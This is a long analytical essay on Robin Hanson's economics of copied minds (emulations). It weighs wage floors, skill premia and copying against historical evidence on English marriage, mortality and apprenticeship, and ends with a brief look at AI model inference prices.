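Hanson's last argument is that growth must eventually fall behind copying, however fast the economy grows now. In *Limits To Growth*, a blog post replying to Caplan, he calculates that if the economy kept doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. There are only about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

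Hanson answered Caplan's point about simulated worlds by asking what a living standard 10^140 times subsistence would be worth to someone. For a life to be that good, a moderately cautious person at subsistence would have to turn down today's average income, twenty times subsistence, for a gamble that delivered that life only if 69 ten-sided dice all came up 1. Hanson doubted that any experience could be that good for creatures like us. Caplan then imagined a single person who is a god in a perfect simulation, and asked why that standard of living shouldn't count as infinite. Hanson replied that even this person would not give up half a normal income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god.

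The gamble shows that human values probably can't support such growth, but minds with other values might. A commenter on *This can't go on*, an essay about the same limits, also notes that intuitions about how much value an atom can hold do not establish a physical limit. The argument still holds if growth never stops, as long as it eventually becomes slower than the population could grow. Hanson expects that slowdown within a million years.

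A faster economy would reach that point much sooner, because doubling every month for 56 years multiplies output as much as doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years. Once growth ended, copies' earnings would fall from 6.6 times the floor to 2.6 times in 57 days, whereas the gradual decline after a golden age in the agrarian model took centuries.

Expansion into space would not keep wages up for long either. Even if copies spread at the speed of light, the matter within their reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent a year after a thousand years. If output grew no faster than the supply of matter, copies with a γ of 90 would earn about 0.3 per cent more than the floor after the first century.

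## What sets the floor, and how well one can live at it

Once growth slows, wages fall back towards the floor, so the long-run prospects of copies depend on how high the floor is. In farming societies, it depended less on how much food people needed than on when they married and how many died of disease. The equation for population growth gives an idea of how much these things mattered. Suppose a new disease kills one extra person in every 1,000 each year, rich and poor alike. Population growth drops by about 1 percentage point per decade, and income must rise until births match deaths again:

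rise in log floor wage = fall in population growth / γ

With the English γ of 0.09 per decade, the rise is 0.01/0.09, or 0.11, so the floor wage goes up by about 12 per cent. A custom that prevents one birth per 1,000 people each year has the same effect.

### Late marriage

The best-known custom of this kind is the European marriage pattern, which John Hajnal described in 1965 and found west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. Women there married at an average age above 23 or 24, more than about 10 to 15 per cent never married, and most households were nuclear families. *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?* (Dennison and Ogilvie, 2014) compiles 4,705 figures from 365 studies covering 39 European countries between the early sixteenth and late nineteenth centuries. The table gives its averages for seven countries.

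| Country | Women's age at first marriage | Women who never married | Households that included other relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 26.8 | 28.0% | 19.2% |
| Netherlands | 26.5 | 9.5% | 17.6% |
| Germany | 26.1 | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| England | 25.2 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Hungary | 20.4 | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Russia | 20.0 | 9.3% | 60.6% |
| Serbia | 19.6 | 1.1% | 44.9% |

Some of these averages are much firmer than others. The English marriage age comes from 250 figures, the Serbian one from nine.

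Several economic historians credit late marriage with the early growth of England and the Netherlands, but Dennison and Ogilvie found that its most extreme forms were associated with stagnation. Austrian women, for example, married later than English women and were more than twice as likely to stay single, yet England was richer. Dennison and Ogilvie also found no evidence that this marriage pattern helped economies by adjusting population to economic trends.

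These are good arguments against the claim that late marriage caused economic growth, but late marriage can still raise the floor, even if couples never react to their wages. The floor also depends on death rates, so we cannot tell from marriage customs alone which country was richer.

### Deaths that raised incomes

Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, argue that Europe became richer partly because more Europeans died. Death rates fall as people get richer in the usual Malthusian model, but in their version death rates rise over part of the income range. The economy can therefore settle at either of two income levels, and a large enough shock can move it from the lower to the higher one.

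The shock in their model is the Black Death, which kills 40 per cent of the population. The survivors earn more and spend a larger share of their income on manufactured goods, which come mostly from towns. European towns were crowded and filthy, with death rates about 50 per cent higher than in the countryside. Higher incomes also let princes collect more tax and fight more wars. Few people died in battle, but armies carried disease. A force of 6,000 men that marched from La Rochelle to northern Italy spread a plague that may have killed a million people. Growing trade also spread infections. These deaths held the population down, which kept incomes high.

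Voigtländer and Voth start from a normal death rate of 3 per cent a year. They estimate that at the peak, in the seventeenth century, war added 0.75 percentage points to this rate, trade 0.25 and unhealthy towns 0.15. In their model, these extra deaths raise the income at which the population settles by about 25 per cent. Maddison's figures show that incomes in Western Europe rose by 30 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Chinese towns were healthier and wars there were at most a quarter as frequent, so in the model China's population can settle at only one income, and the income gains from the plague fade.

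The figure for deaths from trade is little more than a guess, based on how trade spreads HIV in modern Africa. But even with no deaths from trade and a low estimate for war, the share of people living in towns still rises from 2.5 to about 6 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the main version.

The English evidence is a bigger difficulty. By 1630 day wages had returned to their 1300 level, so the gain does not look permanent. Voigtländer and Voth reply that output per head matters more than wages, and cite estimates in which it rose by about a third around 1350 and then held steady until the eighteenth century. Their case therefore depends on how many days people worked, which is also disputed in the rest of English income history.

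It also depends on γ. The birth and death responses in their model imply a γ of about 0.6 per decade, more than six times the 0.09 estimated by Bouscasse and colleagues. At 0.09, the same extra deaths would more than triple the floor wage, far more than Maddison's figures show. So if population responded that weakly, there must have been fewer extra deaths, or something else offset them.

Higher incomes of this kind may not leave people better off, because they come with shorter lives. In a population of constant size, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the death rate. At the lower of the model's two resting incomes, the death rate is 3.0 per cent and life expectancy is 33 years. At the higher, which is about a quarter more, the death rate is about 3.8 per cent and life expectancy is 26 years.

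### How farmers reacted to bad years

When an unfree tenant died in medieval England, the heir paid the lord a fine to take over the land. In *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010) used 12,378 inheritances on the estates of the Bishops of Winchester to track tenant deaths before the Black Death. For nobles, they used official inquiries into the property of the dead. Bad harvests killed people in both groups, tenants at once and nobles about a year later. Nobles presumably had enough to eat, so disease must have caused many of the deaths. Hungry people spread infections as they travelled in search of work or charity.

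This positive check later faded. By 1650, bad harvests caused few extra deaths in most of England, even though real wages had fallen by about a third since the late sixteenth century. In London, where wages were more than 50 per cent higher than elsewhere, the check lasted another hundred years. Kelly and Ó Gráda think poor relief explains both dates, because a national system began in the 1620s and London developed a systematic one about a century later. The timing fits, but parishes also quarantined infected families, and the check returned for a while in the early eighteenth century.

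In the Malthusian model, relief that saves lives also lowers the floor, because births then match deaths at a lower wage. Malthus objected to the poor laws on similar grounds. But after the bad harvest of 1799, which brought Scandinavia close to famine and caused only hardship in England, he conceded that the poor laws had done some good.

Marriage also reacted to bad years. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2011), in *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England*, studied the fines that unfree peasants paid for permission to marry off a daughter. When wheat prices rose by 10 per cent, marriages with small fines fell by about 5 per cent over two years, while those with large fines rose by 4 per cent. Poor couples had to wait, while richer families could buy land from indebted neighbours and settle their children on it. These records miss many of the poorest couples, but registers from 404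 parishes show that marriages also followed real wages between 1540 and 1800. Earlier studies had found little effect because they used national totals, which hide much local variation.

Couples seem to have limited births within marriage too. *Malthus in the Bedroom* (Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf, 2013) followed 80,000 families, with more than 270,000 births, in 26 English parishes between 1540 and 1850. When real wages were low, women married later and the gaps between births were longer, among rich and poor families alike. Hunger can delay conception, so the researchers controlled for wheat prices, temperature, death rates and stillbirths. The link with wages remained, which suggests that couples spaced births on purpose, though national wheat prices are only a rough guide to what a family ate.

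The average gap between births was 929 days. At that spacing, the five and a half years between the marriage ages of Serbian and English women amount to about two births. This large difference existed in good and bad harvest years.

### Two limits on copying

Copies don't marry or depend on harvests, so something else must set their floor. Hanson calls the floor a values limit if it comes from the minds' own unwillingness to be copied for less. At a subsistence limit, a copy that spent any less on itself would produce too little to afford even that lower standard of living.

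A subsistence limit can be well above the hardware cost. In the invented example below, the hardware for one copy costs $10,000 a year. Rest, company and pleasant surroundings help the copy work better, but each addition helps less than the one before. The last column divides total cost by output to give the cost of a year's work at full capacity.

| Spending on comforts | Output, as a share of full capacity | Total cost | Cost of a full year's work |
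|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $10,000 | $16,667 |
| $1,000 | 85% | $11,000 | $12,941 |
| $2,000 | 96% | $12,000 | $12,500 |
| $3,000 | 100% | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| $4,000 | 101% | $14,000 | $13,861 |

Competition pushes the price of a full year's work down to $12,500, the lowest cost in the table. At that price, a copy with $2,000 of comforts earns $12,000, just enough to cover its costs. If it gave up half of its comforts, it would save $1,000 but earn $1,375 less. If it spent another $1,000 on comforts, it would earn only $500 more. The subsistence limit is therefore 20 per cent above the hardware cost, and copies that cut their comforts below that level would lose money under competition, so Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible.

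The values limit can be higher. Hanson's contract lawyer wanted $5,000 on top of her hardware cost, so her copying would stop once her wage fell to $15,000, even if she could work just as well for less. Whichever limit is higher sets the floor. But a values limit holds only while every capable mind insists on that much, and selection may change what minds insist on.

A mind's own standards can limit how many copies are made only if the mind can refuse to be copied. If an owner can copy an AI system without its agreement, subsistence is the only limit. The same is true of stolen emulations. Hanson warns that someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves".

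### Eviction, storage and slow running

Extra deaths raised the floor for farmers because people had enough children to replace the dead only when wages were higher. Copies are much easier to replace. With γ at 90 per decade, as in the earlier illustration, one extra death per 1,000 copies each year raises the floor by about 0.01 per cent. Even if accidents, war or plague destroyed half of all copies every year but left the hardware intact, the floor would rise by only 8 per cent.

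Even eviction, the closest thing copies have to Malthus's positive check, need not be final. If the evicted copy has an earlier backup, or the original is still running, only the experiences since the backup or the copying are lost. Hanson suggests that some people would regard this as death, while others might see it as little worse than having been too drunk to remember a party.

Owners could also save a copy's state before switching it off. Like a death, this removes a worker and stops wages from falling further. But as long as there is idle hardware to run them on, a large stock of stored copies also keeps wages from rising far above the floor. A copy that its owner restarts after a slack season has lost only time, but if no one ever finds it profitable to restart the copy, storage is hard to distinguish from death.

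A copy might also run more slowly. Suppose the cost of running it is proportional to its speed. At a hundredth of full speed, our copy would cost $100 a year instead of $10,000. It would do a hundredth of the work, so for the labour market this is almost the same as a shutdown. Savings of $2,000 would last it 20 years, though it would experience only 73 days in that time, the same as the money would buy at full speed. The benefit of running slowly is that wages have time to recover or hardware has time to get cheaper before the savings run out.

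Supporting unemployed copies could therefore cost very little, since stored copies need no food or housing. Copies may also run at different speeds, which makes yearly pay a misleading measure. When Hanson says that the most willing uploads will work for the lowest wages, he means wages per unit of work produced, not per hour.

### Bread and flowers

We have treated the floor as a sum of money, but how well someone lives on it also depends on what the money buys. *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu 2015) divides all goods into "bread" and "flowers". Bread is anything that helps a population grow, and flowers are things people enjoy that have little effect on births or deaths. The division is one of degree. Beef is a luxury compared with potatoes, but it feeds people better than diamonds do.

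The Malthusian trap holds down only the bread. If each person has more of it than the population needs to replace itself, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Flowers set off no such reaction, so people can have more and more of them. In the simplest version of Wu's model, the standard of living at which the population settles is:

living standard = constant × x × (B/A)^s

Here x is the amount of bread per person at which the population is stable, A is productivity in making bread, B is productivity in making flowers, and s is the share of income that people spend on flowers. Suppose s is one half. If productivity in flowers quadruples, people live twice as well and the population stays the same size. If productivity in bread doubles instead, the population grows until each person has the same amount of bread as before but fewer flowers, and living standards fall by 29 per cent.

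A stronger taste for luxuries also makes people better off in the long run. They buy less bread at first, the population shrinks, and those who remain have more land each. Wu points out that this gain depends on other people dying sooner or never being born.

Wu cites estimates that tea, coffee and sugar had improved English living standards by the equivalent of at least 16 per cent of income by the end of the eighteenth century. Potatoes, by contrast, account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. In Ireland, they supported a much larger but extremely poor population.

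Wu also reports that before 1800 English births and deaths responded strongly to the price of barley and oats, the staples of the poor, and hardly at all to the price of wheat. This evidence is less convincing. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that deaths among medieval tenants followed wheat harvests more closely than harvests of the cheaper grains. They also note that the prices of all grains moved closely together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

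### Why farmers' luxuries did not keep growing

If Wu is right, stagnation before the industrial revolution needs a further explanation. The world's population grew from several million at the beginning of farming to almost a billion in 1800, so productivity in bread must have risen enormously. Living standards could have stayed level only if productivity in flowers rose at the same pace for thousands of years. Wu thinks it would naturally have risen faster, because craftsmen can divide their work and keep their methods secret more easily than farmers can.

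Wu's answer is migration and conquest. People tend to leave places with plenty of food but few luxuries for places where life is more pleasant, and they take their techniques with them. Better ways of growing food therefore spread, while better ways of making luxuries stay where they are. Rich societies also attract invaders. Song China, which had a large manufacturing sector, lost its northern half to the Jurchens, whom the Mongols later conquered.

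Wu simulated a world of 100 regions in which productivity in luxuries grew twice as fast as in necessities. Without migrants who carried techniques, average living standards rose about tenfold over 10,000 years. Such migrants eliminated the rise, even when only one person in 1,000 would move in a typical year to a neighbouring region twice as rich.

In this version, newcomers' techniques replace local ones even when the local ones are better, which is plausible after an invasion but not after peaceful migration. When Wu let people adopt only better techniques, living standards rose slowly for thousands of years before levelling off.

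There is good evidence that people moved in the direction Wu describes. Between 1600 and 1650, the towns of northern Europe grew by 0.32 per cent a year although deaths exceeded births by 0.33 per cent, and migrants from the countryside made up the difference. But the migration does not show that the migrants' techniques displaced those of the towns. Wu also admits that the theory is partly a tautology. If luxuries are by definition goods that people enjoy at the expense of their group's growth, competition between groups is bound to limit them.

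### What cheap comforts could do for copies

For a copy, hardware is like bread, because cheaper machines mean more copies. Music, scenery and company are like flowers in that they improve a copy's life without adding to the number of copies, unless they help it work. Many of these could be very cheap, since millions of copies can share one design for a virtual garden. Caplan argued in a 2009 Econlib post that few people would care whether a simulated world was accurate down to the microscopic level. One reader replied that enhanced minds would have sharper senses, and so would need more computing power to keep their worlds convincing.

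In Wu's model, faster chips alone would not improve copies' lives, because they make minds and scenery cheaper in the same proportion and leave the ratio B/A unchanged. Copies gain if scenery becomes cheaper relative to minds, for example through better graphics software. They lose if engineers find a way to run a mind on half the hardware, which is equivalent to introducing the potato.

The invented example gives a similar result, even though its employers care only about output. If comforts fall to a quarter of their price, employers get a year's work most cheaply by giving each copy the comforts that used to cost $3,000. If the hardware cost halves instead, they do best to spend only $1,000 on comforts for each copy, because running more copies has become cheaper than keeping each one at its best.

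Low pay and pleasant surroundings could therefore go together. Wescott's profile of Hanson describes an emulation's life as Hanson presents it to his students. The economy is fiercely competitive, but retirement is not far off and nobody fears death. The office window looks out on sunlit spires and tree-lined boulevards, although the city is really racks of computers and the pipes that cool them.

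### Whether competition would remove them

Hanson expects selection to eliminate "frills", meaning spending that does not contribute enough to long-term productivity. An office with a view, for example, would survive only if the view kept the worker productive or cost almost nothing.

Copies have less protection against this than Wu's farmers had. A farmer who gave up flowers could buy more bread but would have been less attractive as a husband. Luxuries helped individuals marry and have children, even if they kept the population as a whole smaller. A copy needs no partner to reproduce, so one that gives up its luxuries can spend all the savings on making more copies.

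How quickly this would happen depends on what the luxury costs. Suppose again that γ is 90 per decade, and that copies use what they save as they would use higher pay. If a virtual garden costs 0.1 per cent of a copy's income, the population of copies that do without it grows about 0.9 percentage points a year faster, and its ratio to the others doubles in 77 years. If the luxury costs 10 per cent of income, the ratio doubles in about nine months.

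Free time is therefore much more at risk than scenery. A copy at leisure occupies the same hardware as a copy at work. If it takes a fifth of its time off, beyond the rest it needs to work well, the hardware for those hours costs $2,000 a year in our example. Scenery is also at some risk. Hanson notes that uploads can relax in any virtual world they want, but the worlds they work in must reflect the real objects and problems they deal with.

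Wu's own mechanism would probably matter less among copies, because it requires techniques to travel with people. Wu thinks printing had already weakened it. The design of a virtual garden is a file that anyone can send anywhere, so good luxuries could spread as easily as good ways of running minds.

Even if the frills disappear, copies need not suffer as poor farmers did. They don't lose infant children, and no one has to make them feel hunger or illness. Hanson adds that uploads who choose to copy themselves must prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. A new copy remembers that decision and initially shares the values behind it, but it might change its mind after years of hard work. A life at the values limit is only just worth living, even to the mind that accepts the least.

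There isn't even that assurance when an owner imposes the subsistence limit. Comforts survive in the example because they raise output by more than they cost. If fear or pain raised output more cheaply, the same competition would favour them. In the blog post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson mentions the common worry that firms will enslave their workers, drug them into submission or trick them with ideology. He also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who calls the present a "dream time" in which we are unusually safe from "multipolar traps", where competition forces everyone to give up things they value.

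## What changes when copies inherit skills

The floor wage in the earlier examples covers the cost of running a copy and keeping it productive. A human labourer's floor wage also had to cover the cost of raising replacements. Copying removes almost all of that cost, since a new copy starts as an adult with the original's training.

### Raising and training a human worker

*Life-Cycle Living Standards of Intact and Disrupted English Working Families, 1260-1850* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2020) models the budgets of labouring families. In the model, a child consumes half as much as an adult and leaves home at 15, so raising one costs as much as keeping an adult for seven and a half years. Children can start earning at about six, and many families needed the money. Before the Black Death and again in the long seventeenth century, an average family could reach a "respectable" standard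 of living only if all its working-age children worked year-round.

*Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* (Hooper, Gurven and colleagues, 2015) measured this dependence among the Tsimane', who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. The researchers recorded who produced and ate food among 1,254 people in eight communities, over an average of 14 months. Children consumed more than they produced for most of their first two decades. At about age ten, a child received 700 to 800 more calories a day from its parents than it gave them.

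Much of this long childhood goes into learning. *The importance of elders*, a comparison of food production over the lifespan, reports that chimpanzees can feed themselves by the age of five. At 30, a chimpanzee has 21 per cent of its lifetime food production ahead of it, while a human hunter-gatherer has 66 per cent, because human ways of getting food take much longer to master.

Craft skills took longer still. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2017) emphasise in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* that much pre-industrial knowledge was tacit, and that young apprentices learned it in person from older masters. A master could teach only a few apprentices at a time, and each had to start from the beginning.

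In eighteenth-century England, an apprenticeship lasted at least seven years. Minns and Wallis (2011), in *Why did (pre-industrial) firms train?*, used tax and guild records to find out what families paid for one. Masters in most crafts charged less than £10, at a time when an unskilled building worker outside London earned about £12 a year. The apprentice's lost earnings cost more, which Minns and Wallis value at about £26 after deducting the cost of his keep. In total, training in a craft could cost a family up to three years of a labourer's pay. Labourers made up about 24 per cent of workers, but their sons were only 4 per cent of the apprentices who paid a fee.

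### More children or better-trained ones

Each child needed its own food and training, so parents with a given income could spend less on each child if they had more children. Many economists think this trade-off helped end the Malthusian trap. In their account, new technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and taught them more. As a result, higher income no longer led to a larger population.

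Parents who choose to have few children may also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to test whether large families produced less skilled children. Klemp and Weisdorf (2018), in *Fecundity, Fertility and the Formation of Human Capital*, used differences in family size that parents had not chosen. They measured the time between wedding and first birth in records from 26 English parishes. Couples who took longer to conceive had fewer children, mostly because of biological luck. One fewer surviving sibling raised a child's chance of learning to write by 7.3 percentage points and of entering a skilled occupation by 7.9 points. The effect did not appear in families of higher rank, which could presumably afford to train all their children.

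Clark and Cummins (2016), in *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780-1880*, found almost no such effect. They traced 10,000 men with rare surnames who married between 1780 and 1879, along with their 59,000 children. Each additional sibling lowered the chance of a skilled occupation by only 0.9 percentage points. In a 2019 revision, they applied Klemp and Weisdorf's method to their own data and got 0.8 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero.

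Klemp and Weisdorf's estimate for skilled work uses only 652 people, and its 99 per cent margin of error just includes 0.9 points. The larger sample deserves more weight, though it covers a later period and the trade-off may have been stronger earlier. Clark and Cummins do find that children from large families died with less wealth, but only where there was an inheritance to divide. It is therefore doubtful that children with more siblings were much less skilled.

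### The price of skill before industry

The skill premium is the percentage by which skilled workers' wages exceed those of unskilled workers. Van Zanden (2009), in *The skill premium and the 'Great Divergence'*, measured it from the pay of construction craftsmen and labourers in more than a dozen European countries and regions and in several parts of Asia. In western Europe, the premium averaged 128 per cent before the Black Death and 55 per cent from the early fifteenth to the late nineteenth century.

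Jensen and Luo (2024), in *The plague, the skill-premium, and the road to modern economic growth*, explain the drop with a model in which young people choose whether to learn a trade. If skilled work pays more than enough to cover the training, more people train and the premium falls. If it pays too little, nobody trains. The wages settle where:

skilled wage = unskilled wage + cost of one person's training, with interest

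Guilds made training expensive by barring anyone who had not completed the full apprenticeship from the trade. Some people who would have trained for two or three years and worked as semi-skilled craftsmen had to choose between seven years and none. After the plague, survivors had more savings and interest rates in Europe fell by about half, so more families could finance the seven years. The number of skilled workers rose and their wage premium fell.

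This explanation works only if guilds enforced their rules well enough to keep half-trained workers from undercutting craftsmen. Many apprentices did leave early, but Jensen and Luo see little sign that they lowered skilled wages. In any case, the premium stayed large for centuries because each new craftsman had to be trained from scratch.

### Hanson's wage formula

Copies can share the cost of one training. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that once factories can make enough computers quickly, the wage in each kind of job must fall to the sum of three amounts:

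wage = hardware cost + (training cost / number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to get two capable minds to compete for the job

Suppose that training a mind as a lawyer costs $1 million, and the training stays useful for ten years. Hardware costs $10,000 a year, as in the earlier examples. If we ignore interest and the extra pay for competition, the wage depends on the number of copies as follows.

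| Trained copies | Training cost per copy per year | Wage | Premium over an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1,000% |
| 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | $100 | $10,100 | 1% |
| 1 million | $0.10 | $10,000.10 | 0.001% |

With ten copies, the premium is between the western European averages before and after the plague. With a million copies, a lawyer earns only ten cents a year more than a copy with no training, because another lawyer costs hardly more to make than another unskilled worker. This is true even though the training is as long and difficult as before and the lawyer's work may be worth far more than $10,000 to clients.

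Copying also reverses the trade-off that parents faced. Suppose further training would make the lawyer 1 per cent more productive. At a wage of $10,000, that is worth $100 a year per copy, or $1,000 over ten years. Someone who runs ten copies would pay up to $10,000 for the training, while someone who runs a million would pay up to $1 billion. So the more copies a mind has, the more it is worth spending on its training. Competition could then push total spending on training very high, even if the cost per copy remains small.

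For the same reasons, one mind could fill an occupation. Hanson told io9 that one emulation could train as a good lawyer and then be copied to supply a billion good lawyers. The best human lawyer in a city has limited hours, so other clients hire someone slightly worse for slightly less. Copying removes that limit. If the best copyable lawyer sells its work at cost, a rival that does 5 per cent less work on the same hardware can charge only $9,500 a year, which is less than its computer costs. A small difference in ability that would slightly reduce a human lawyer's income could therefore leave a copyable mind with no work.

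### Who can charge more than the running cost

But if two equally good minds compete for the same clients, both may fail to recover their training costs. Each can win clients by undercutting the other until the price falls to $10,000, and both then lose the $1 million they spent on training. Anyone who foresees this will not train the second mind. Hanson's formula includes extra pay for competition because a second mind must expect some profit before it enters. In 1994, Hanson compared trained uploads to software, which sells for much more than the cost of another copy because sales must also pay for development.

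A large markup would still attract rivals. Suppose the only trained lawyer has a million copies and charges $15,000 a year for each, earning $5 billion a year above the hardware cost. If a rival with half a million idle computers took half of this business for one day at the same price, it would earn almost $7 million above the hardware cost, seven times the $1 million it spent on training. Entering would therefore be worthwhile even if prices collapsed the next day. The markup can last only if the first lawyer has something that a rival cannot get for $1 million.

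Talent might earn rent the way fertile land does. A tenant will pay extra for a field that yields more than the next one. Similarly, if the best lawyer does 5 per cent more work than the next best on the same hardware, and the next best costs $10,000 a year, clients will pay up to $10,500 for the best. With a million copies, the difference comes to $500 million a year.

An emulation's blueprint can run on any number of computers, so unlike land, it is scarce only if someone restricts its use. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Ems Like Alters?* argued that the blueprint could take the place of land altogether, and that its owner would then collect the rent. But even an owner who restricts its use cannot charge more than the mind's advantage over its closest competitor.

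If copies own themselves, any limit on copying has to come from within the family, meaning all the copies of one original. Suppose a family charges $10,500 a year for each of its lawyers. One member could make an extra copy and hire it out for $10,400, at a profit of $400 a year, but the lower price would hurt the whole family. Hanson suggested that some families would stop members from copying themselves freely and decide centrally how many copies to make. In others, informal pressure might be enough. Agreements between rival families would be harder to keep.

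English guilds did something similar by limiting how many apprentices each master could train, often to one or two at a time. Minns and Wallis compared the fees that London masters inside and outside the guilds charged apprentices. Guild booksellers charged £74 on average and other booksellers £46, presumably because apprentices expected the guild to protect their earnings later. Among plasterers, whose trade had lost its protection after the Great Fire of 1666, the fees were almost the same, at £6.80 and £7.00. An occupation can therefore collect rent for generations, but only as long as it controls entry.

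Theft would make such control difficult. Someone who steals a trained mind has no training to pay for and can profit at any price above the hardware cost. Masters in eighteenth-century England faced a milder problem, since many apprentices left before their work had repaid the cost of teaching them. Masters protected themselves by charging a fee in advance, which was as much as 20 per cent higher for gentlemen's sons from elsewhere, who were more likely to leave. Such a fee would not protect the owner of a copyable mind, because copies of one stolen mind could supply the whole market, whereas a runaway apprentice added only one half-trained worker to the trade.

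Hanson expected uploads to guard themselves closely. They might keep their brains in physical skulls that destroy the contents if anyone breaks in, and refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. But he told io9 that some emulations would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. A single good open-source lawyer would remove the markup on every lawyer who was no better.

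Even where the price of a copy's work stays high, the copy may not receive the money. A family of copies that owns itself can share the rent among its members, but an owner who controls the copies can keep the rent and spend only what it takes to keep them productive. Hanson pointed out in the same interview that supply and demand determine prices but not who owns what. Legal protection for trained minds could therefore make their owners rich without raising the copies' pay.

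### Skills that age

Training loses its value when technology, laws or customers' tastes change. If the lawyer's training stayed useful for one year instead of ten, each of the million copies would have to earn $1 a year instead of ten cents to cover its cost. Rapid change would therefore restore the skill premium only in occupations with few copies.

The copies themselves could fare much worse. Suppose a new tax code costs $20,000 to learn. Retraining a million lawyers individually would cost $20 billion, while retraining one and copying it a million times would cost $20,000 plus the cost of copying. The new copies could run on the same computers as the old ones. In *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson recalls a 2008 forecast that employers would make millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained emulation and evict them once their training became obsolete. A human worker with outdated skills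 still has some protection, because a replacement also needs years of training.

Minds may also lose their ability to learn. Hanson thinks complex systems become fragile as they adapt, so an emulation's useful career might last several centuries of its own experience. Owners could get around this limit by saving a copy while the mind is still flexible and training it again from there. This works well for skills a teacher can pass on, but the copy would start without anything the older mind learned after the backup.

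### Knowledge of one workplace

Some knowledge is useful only in one place. When *The Age of Em* came out, a reader on Econlib asked why anyone would keep an emulation running after it had finished a task, when a user could start an emulated chef, get a recipe and switch the chef off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

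An employer cannot spread the cost of learning one client's affairs over a million copies. If the learning takes $20,000 worth of work and the client needs one lawyer for ten years, it costs $2,000 a year. That adds 20 per cent to the hardware cost, whereas legal training adds only ten cents. So experience with a particular client, machine or team could still earn a premium when general training no longer does. That premium would shrink if the client needed a hundred lawyers and could copy the one who already knew the business.

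Keeping a copy for its local knowledge makes sense only if that knowledge is worth more than the computer time saved by ending the copy. An emulation that works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen needs a computer around the clock, while a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs it for only a third of that time. Hanson considered this saving so large that most working emulations would be short-lived. This depends on inherited skill, because a one-day career could not pay for a human education.

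When a copy ends after a day, its experience from that day is lost. If a permanent worker's hardware costs $10,000 a year, using daily copies instead saves about $6,700, so a permanent worker is worth keeping only if its memory of earlier days is worth more than that. This might be true of doctors who see the same patients for years but not of people who check invoices. Employers could also use one permanent copy that knows the client and temporary copies that help with single tasks.

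Having to learn local knowledge would also slow the first copies down. In 1994, Hanson noted that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A fast upload could read the textbooks quickly, but its first colleagues would be humans working at human speed. The premium for human experience might therefore last longer than the premium for formal qualifications.

### The value of different minds

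A million copies of one lawyer may also share blind spots. Suppose a lawyer has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw in a contract. If ten unrelated lawyers who each have the same chance read the contract, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is one in ten billion. Ten fresh copies of one lawyer will tend to overlook the same things, so the chance that all of them miss it could remain close to one in ten.

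This makes a second mind worth paying for even if it is slightly worse than the first. Hanson accepts that a large family of copies would be disadvantaged in trades that reward creativity. He thinks standardisation could help in trades such as contract law, because clients who have worked with one copy know what to expect from the others.

Copies also drift apart as their experiences differ, and Hanson expects members of a million-copy family to try hard to be different from one another. But a few differences in experience may not replace a different upbringing or education. New children could bring new perspectives, but Hanson thinks they would rarely be worth their cost if there were enough adult minds to choose from. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects between a few hundred and a thousand scanned people to supply all the variety the economy needs.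 If he is right, a few hundred originals could earn rent from their different ways of thinking, but the billions of people who are never scanned could not.

### A partial test with today's AI

AI companies already sell the work of systems that they train once and run as many copies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the cost of running its models over 24 hours in February 2025 in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the hardware cost about $87,000. If every user had paid the list price of its R1 model, DeepSeek would have taken in about $562,000, almost six and a half times as much. Its actual revenue was much lower because it charged less for another model, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free.

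A list price so far above the running cost fits Hanson's comparison with software, since the developer also has to pay for training, but it doesn't show that the markup will last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on a set of difficult science questions fell about 40-fold a year. Competition between similar models probably contributed, but so did better chips and more efficient software, which lower the running cost, so the price decline alone doesn't show how much of the markup disappeared.

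Company profits are also a poor test of Hanson's formula. A developer can sell every answer for more than it costs to produce and still lose money, because it is also paying to train the next model. Such losses are compatible with the formula if developers expect to spread training costs over many more users, or if rivals force them to keep spending on better training.

All of this revenue goes to the companies, and the models receive no wage. The prices can therefore show whether the owner of a trained mind can charge more than its running cost, but not what a copy would earn if it could negotiate its own pay.

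## Which minds get copied

In Hanson's example of the contract lawyers, a few willing minds bring wages down even if most refuse to be copied. A single mind could be enough, and its copies could fill the market quickly. Suppose lawyers earn $60,000 a year and all refuse to be copied for less, except one who accepts $12,000. If copies respond to wages as strongly as in the earlier illustration (γ at 90 per decade), this mind will have a million copies within a year, as long as wages stay near $60,000 and enough computers are available. Economists had already studied how one kind of family could take over a farming population in a similar way.

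### Selection among farmers

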